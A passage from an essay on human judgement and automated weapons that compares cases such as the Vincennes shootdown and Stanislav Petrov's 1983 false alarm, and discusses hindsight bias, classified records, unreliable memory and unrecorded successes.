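| Lavender (disputed) | Yes, in about 20 seconds | More time, and evidence beyond the target's sex |
| Zaporizhzhia | The launch, but apparently not the target | Keeping the drone out of the city |
| Ramos's platoon | Yes, the platoon leader | A source that did not depend on the same expectations |

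An approval rule alone would clearly have helped only in the F/A-18 case. It might have helped at Zaporizhzhia if the operator wanted to spare civilians. In the other cases, the person needed better information or the willingness to doubt what everyone else was saying. An academy can have cadets practise that doubt by placing them in a team that is confident but wrong.

### What the record leaves out

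Militaries keep much of the evidence secret. The Defense Science Board published a short summary and classified the full report, and censors removed many passages from the Vincennes inquiry. Published findings can also mislead. The Vincennes crew said in radio warnings that the ship was in international waters, but in 1992 Crowe acknowledged on television that it had been in Iranian waters. The ship's location matters for judging why the crew were in a gunfight, though it does not change what they saw on their screens.

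It is harder to correct for hindsight, because investigators had weeks to study tapes of an aircraft that Rogers had under four minutes to assess. Even his superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had mattered. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought it might have been pivotal and censured the air-defence adviser for not checking it. Crowe doubted that it had settled the matter and recommended withdrawing the censure, and the secretary of defense did so. Waiting can also be a mistake, and Rogers remembered the USS Stark, a frigate that failed to stop an Iraqi missile attack in 1987 and lost 37 sailors.

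Participants' memories are not a safe substitute for recorded data. Several of the Vincennes crew were certain that the airliner was at about 7,800 feet when they fired, but it was above 12,000. Fogarty traced the lower figure to the tapes, which showed the aircraft at 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea. One man said he could not get the number out of his mind. Ramos's account, written 17 years later and without any tapes, deserves some of the same caution, even though he had good reason to make himself look better and did not.

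Successes are seldom recorded. One exception is the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, though his story became widely known only years later. Nobody holds an inquiry when an operator checks a second screen and decides not to fire on an airliner, or when an automatic gun destroys a mortar round over a crowded base. Without those cases, nobody can calculate how often operators prevent machine errors or how often automated weapons save lives. Armed forces could begin to count them by having crews report near misses, as airline pilots do, and by keeping weapon data from attacks that went well.
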